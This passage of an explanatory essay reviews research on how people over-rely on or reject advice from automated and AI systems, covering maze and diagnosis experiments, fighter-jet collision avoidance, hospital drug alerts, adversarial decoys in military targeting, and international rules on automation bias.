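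Later work found that explanations can help when they make an AI's answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. People followed wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation simplified checking, for instance by marking the route. Tracing a marked route to see whether it hits a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze. Highlighted words in a review don't save this effort, because the reader still has to judge the whole review.

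Explanations of how AI models read medical images often fail to protect clinicians from a faulty model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients struggling to breathe. Unaided, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. A good AI model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations gave no statistically significant protection against the biased model, even though some highlighted plainly irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

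Agreement with a system is a poor measure of success. Pritchett and Hansman, in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, found that people in a flight simulator agreed more with collision alerts when the display matched the logic behind the alerts. That is an improvement only if the alerts are usually right. Likewise, the Israeli finding that fuller information removed the reluctance to approve strikes based on AI shows an improvement only if the AI is usually right.

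### Letting people change the answer

Some people reject a machine's answer because they can't adjust it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast students' test scores and let them choose whether to use an imperfect statistical model. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. In another experiment, participants were more likely to choose the model even if they could adjust its forecasts by only two points. Participants who could make adjustments produced more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used the model.

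Here feeling in control mattered more than having control, which is a reason for caution. If the model is bad, letting people adjust its answers by two points will make them more willing to accept it without giving them enough room to correct it. The method also works only for answers that can be adjusted by degrees. An officer can move a supply convoy's departure by half an hour, but can't slightly adjust a recommendation to strike a building. The officer could still change the assumptions behind that recommendation, such as how recent the images must be, and see whether it changes.

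### Asking for a judgement first

A person who sees the machine's answer before thinking about the problem may never think about it independently. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that this changes how nuclear safety reviewers work, so gradually that they may not notice. Researchers have tested the reverse order in several experiments.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing an ingredient, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But the designs that worked best were the least popular, and they most helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

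Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed.

When an AI is strong, it may matter little whether people see its opinion before or after forming their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians a diagnostic chatbot. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw its opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The three-point gap may be due to chance. Judging first protects people from an AI's mistakes, so it helps less when the AI makes fewer of them.

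Having operators record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation takes time. If a system produces 80 recommendations an hour, spending 30 seconds on each judgement would take 40 minutes of every hour. A headquarters could instead require independent judgements only for a random sample of recommendations and for every irreversible action. The recorded judgements would be useful even when nobody changes their mind, because they show how well people do without the system.

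### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, whereas the US Air Force has used its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) for more than a decade. When a fighter aircraft is about to hit the ground because its pilot is disoriented or has blacked out, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. It gives the pilot no recommendation to accept or reject, so it isn't decision support, but pilots can switch it off, and leaving it on is a form of reliance.

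The system had been in development since at least 1983, and pilots at first met it with "fierce resistance" despite its potential to save their lives, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of slides from the air-safety society ASASI.

Earlier systems only warned pilots, so they could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness, and other pilots found the warnings annoying. FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* describes a study of British airlines in 2005–06 in which terrain-warning systems produced seven false or nuisance warnings for every genuine one. Other research had found that pilots often delayed reacting.

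The designers of Auto-GCAS put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding collisions third. The ranking makes sense because the system can't save pilots who switch it off. Suppose one version prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but half of the pilots turn it off. It would prevent 49% of crashes overall, fewer than a version that prevents 90% and that every pilot leaves on.

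To find out what pilots would tolerate, engineers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget", the time between when an automatic pull-up stops seeming premature and when it becomes too late to clear the ground. The software has to act within this time, which might be 1.5 seconds.

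Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about the system. The pilots said they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests and its pull-up, which was like the one they had learned in training. Two arrowheads on the display, which move toward each other as the danger grows, let them see when the system was about to act. They were test pilots with extensive experience of the system, so their opinions may not match those of pilots in an ordinary squadron.

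Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) later surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots for *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, asking how their opinions had developed, including how stories and reputation had influenced them.

Pilots soon had stories of the system saving aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* credits it with saving its first F-16 from certain collision in Syria, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. These saves are unusually clear evidence because when the software pulls up an aircraft that is diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot, there is little doubt that it would otherwise have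 crashed. Pilots can also tell one another who was saved. The interviews can't separate the effect of these stories on trust from the effect of the pilots' own growing experience.

The number of saves also leaves out what pilots disliked, such as unnecessary pull-ups, and how often they flew with the system off. The U.S. Air Force also reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure over 103 test flights, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.2% under the same conditions.

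Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively and use the arrowheads to judge how low they can go. The 98% target was based on the assumption that pilots would fly as they did before.

### Alerts and AI diagnosis in hospitals

Clinicians override many alerts when hospitals don't limit nuisance alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians and found that they became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

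A high override rate doesn't by itself mean that clinicians are careless. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, about half of which clinicians overrode. They overrode warnings about allergies and about patients' kidneys at almost the same rate, but when the researchers reviewed a sample of overrides, they judged most of the allergy overrides appropriate and most of the kidney overrides inappropriate.

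| Type of alert | Overridden, per 100 alerts | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77 | 71 | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78 | 9 | 69 |

Telling clinicians to override fewer alerts would have been good advice for kidney alerts but bad advice for allergy alerts. It is better to remove the useless allergy alerts so that clinicians can give more attention to the rest.

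Hospitals can also rank alerts by danger. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital whose software ranked alerts with one where all alerts looked alike. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. They accepted all of the most severe alerts at the first and 34% at the second, but the first hospital's software required them to accept these alerts.

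Blocking a doctor's order can harm patients. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (2010), by Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, describes a trial with 1,981 clinicians in which an alert made it very difficult to prescribe a blood thinner with an antibiotic, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. Clinicians abandoned the combination after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% after ordinary ones. The researchers ended the trial early because four patients had waited too long for drugs they needed.

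Doctors have both over-relied on AI diagnoses and neglected them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans after showing them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

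In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fifty doctors worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The doctors with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors with access may have rejected good answers or written worse prompts than the researchers did. GPT-4 is now an old model, so doctors who make equally little use of a current one probably miss out on a larger gain in accuracy.

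### Enemies who deceive and results that never come

An enemy may deliberately try to cause errors in a military system, which isn't a concern for software that detects terrain or assesses a patient's kidneys. An enemy who builds a decoy wants the system to be confident and wrong, so checking only low-confidence recommendations would miss the best decoys. An explanation that highlights a gun barrel and tracks doesn't help if the enemy copied those parts. A good track record also gives the enemy a reason to find out what the system can't detect.

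Training carries over better, provided someone plays the enemy. A team with paint, nets and inflatable tanks can look for new ways to fool a system and show operators the results before a real opponent does. Having people make their own judgment before they see the machine's carries over when there is time for it, particularly if they use a different source from the machine.

Results are harder to supply. Commanders could mix cases with known answers into an analyst's queue, much as airport security agencies insert images of fictitious weapons into the scans that screeners check. A unit that receives two real results a week could add 20 test cases a week and collect 100 results in five weeks instead of a year. Commanders would have to ensure that nobody could act on the test cases, which would measure performance only against tricks that the testers already knew.

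CNN's sources claimed that officials bypassed repeated warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. If they did, investigators should find out how many earlier warnings of that kind had been useless. If most were, an order to take every warning seriously would achieve little.

Armed forces also need a way to test whether such training, design and rules work. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Army project that collected questionnaires and recordings from 114 soldiers using armed drones, four-legged robots and planning software. One live exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The questionnaire asked soldiers to compare AI with a "battle buddy", but their answers did not group together as they would if it clearly measured trust, and the team plans to revise it. Even with a perfect questionnaire,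 testers could not tell whether soldiers' trust was well calibrated unless they also knew how reliable the system was.

### What official rules require

Dozens of states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments that the United States launched in 2023. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. The states agree to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and can't do, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

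The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is a provisional December draft from a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons. Under the draft, states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", test the weapons in realistic simulations, train operators and commanders, and provide understandable interfaces. The draft includes no test of whether these measures have worked. It applies only to autonomous weapons, so it doesn't cover a system like Maven, whose users approve each strike.

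Governments argued over how strong the provision should be. Ukraine's delegate asked for "must" instead of "should", arguing that reducing bias is one of the precautions the law already requires in an attack (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, an automatic transcript of the September talks). In a March statement to the group, Stop Killer Robots had asked for the whole text to become a binding treaty (*Box IV*, 2026).

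The day before the group adopted its report, the draft still contained the provisions on automation bias, and Peru's delegate supported them, according to a second transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey agreed on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to the United Nations record of its statement. In November, a review conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

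The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't apply to military systems, requires providers of high-risk AI to help the people overseeing it stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough, since the bias also depends on a system's design and the setting where people use it. Bahner's experiment supports their doubt, because people who had only heard that the software could fail checked it less than people who had seen it fail.

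Neither the Declaration nor the December draft has a comparable provision on rejecting good advice. Training people in what a system can and can't do might reduce the problem indirectly, but neither text asks states to look for it. Staff who dismiss a system's correct warning that a building is a school may kill the people inside, even though they have shown no automation bias. The omission would be understandable if rejecting good advice only meant missing a military target, which is usually less bad than killing civilians.
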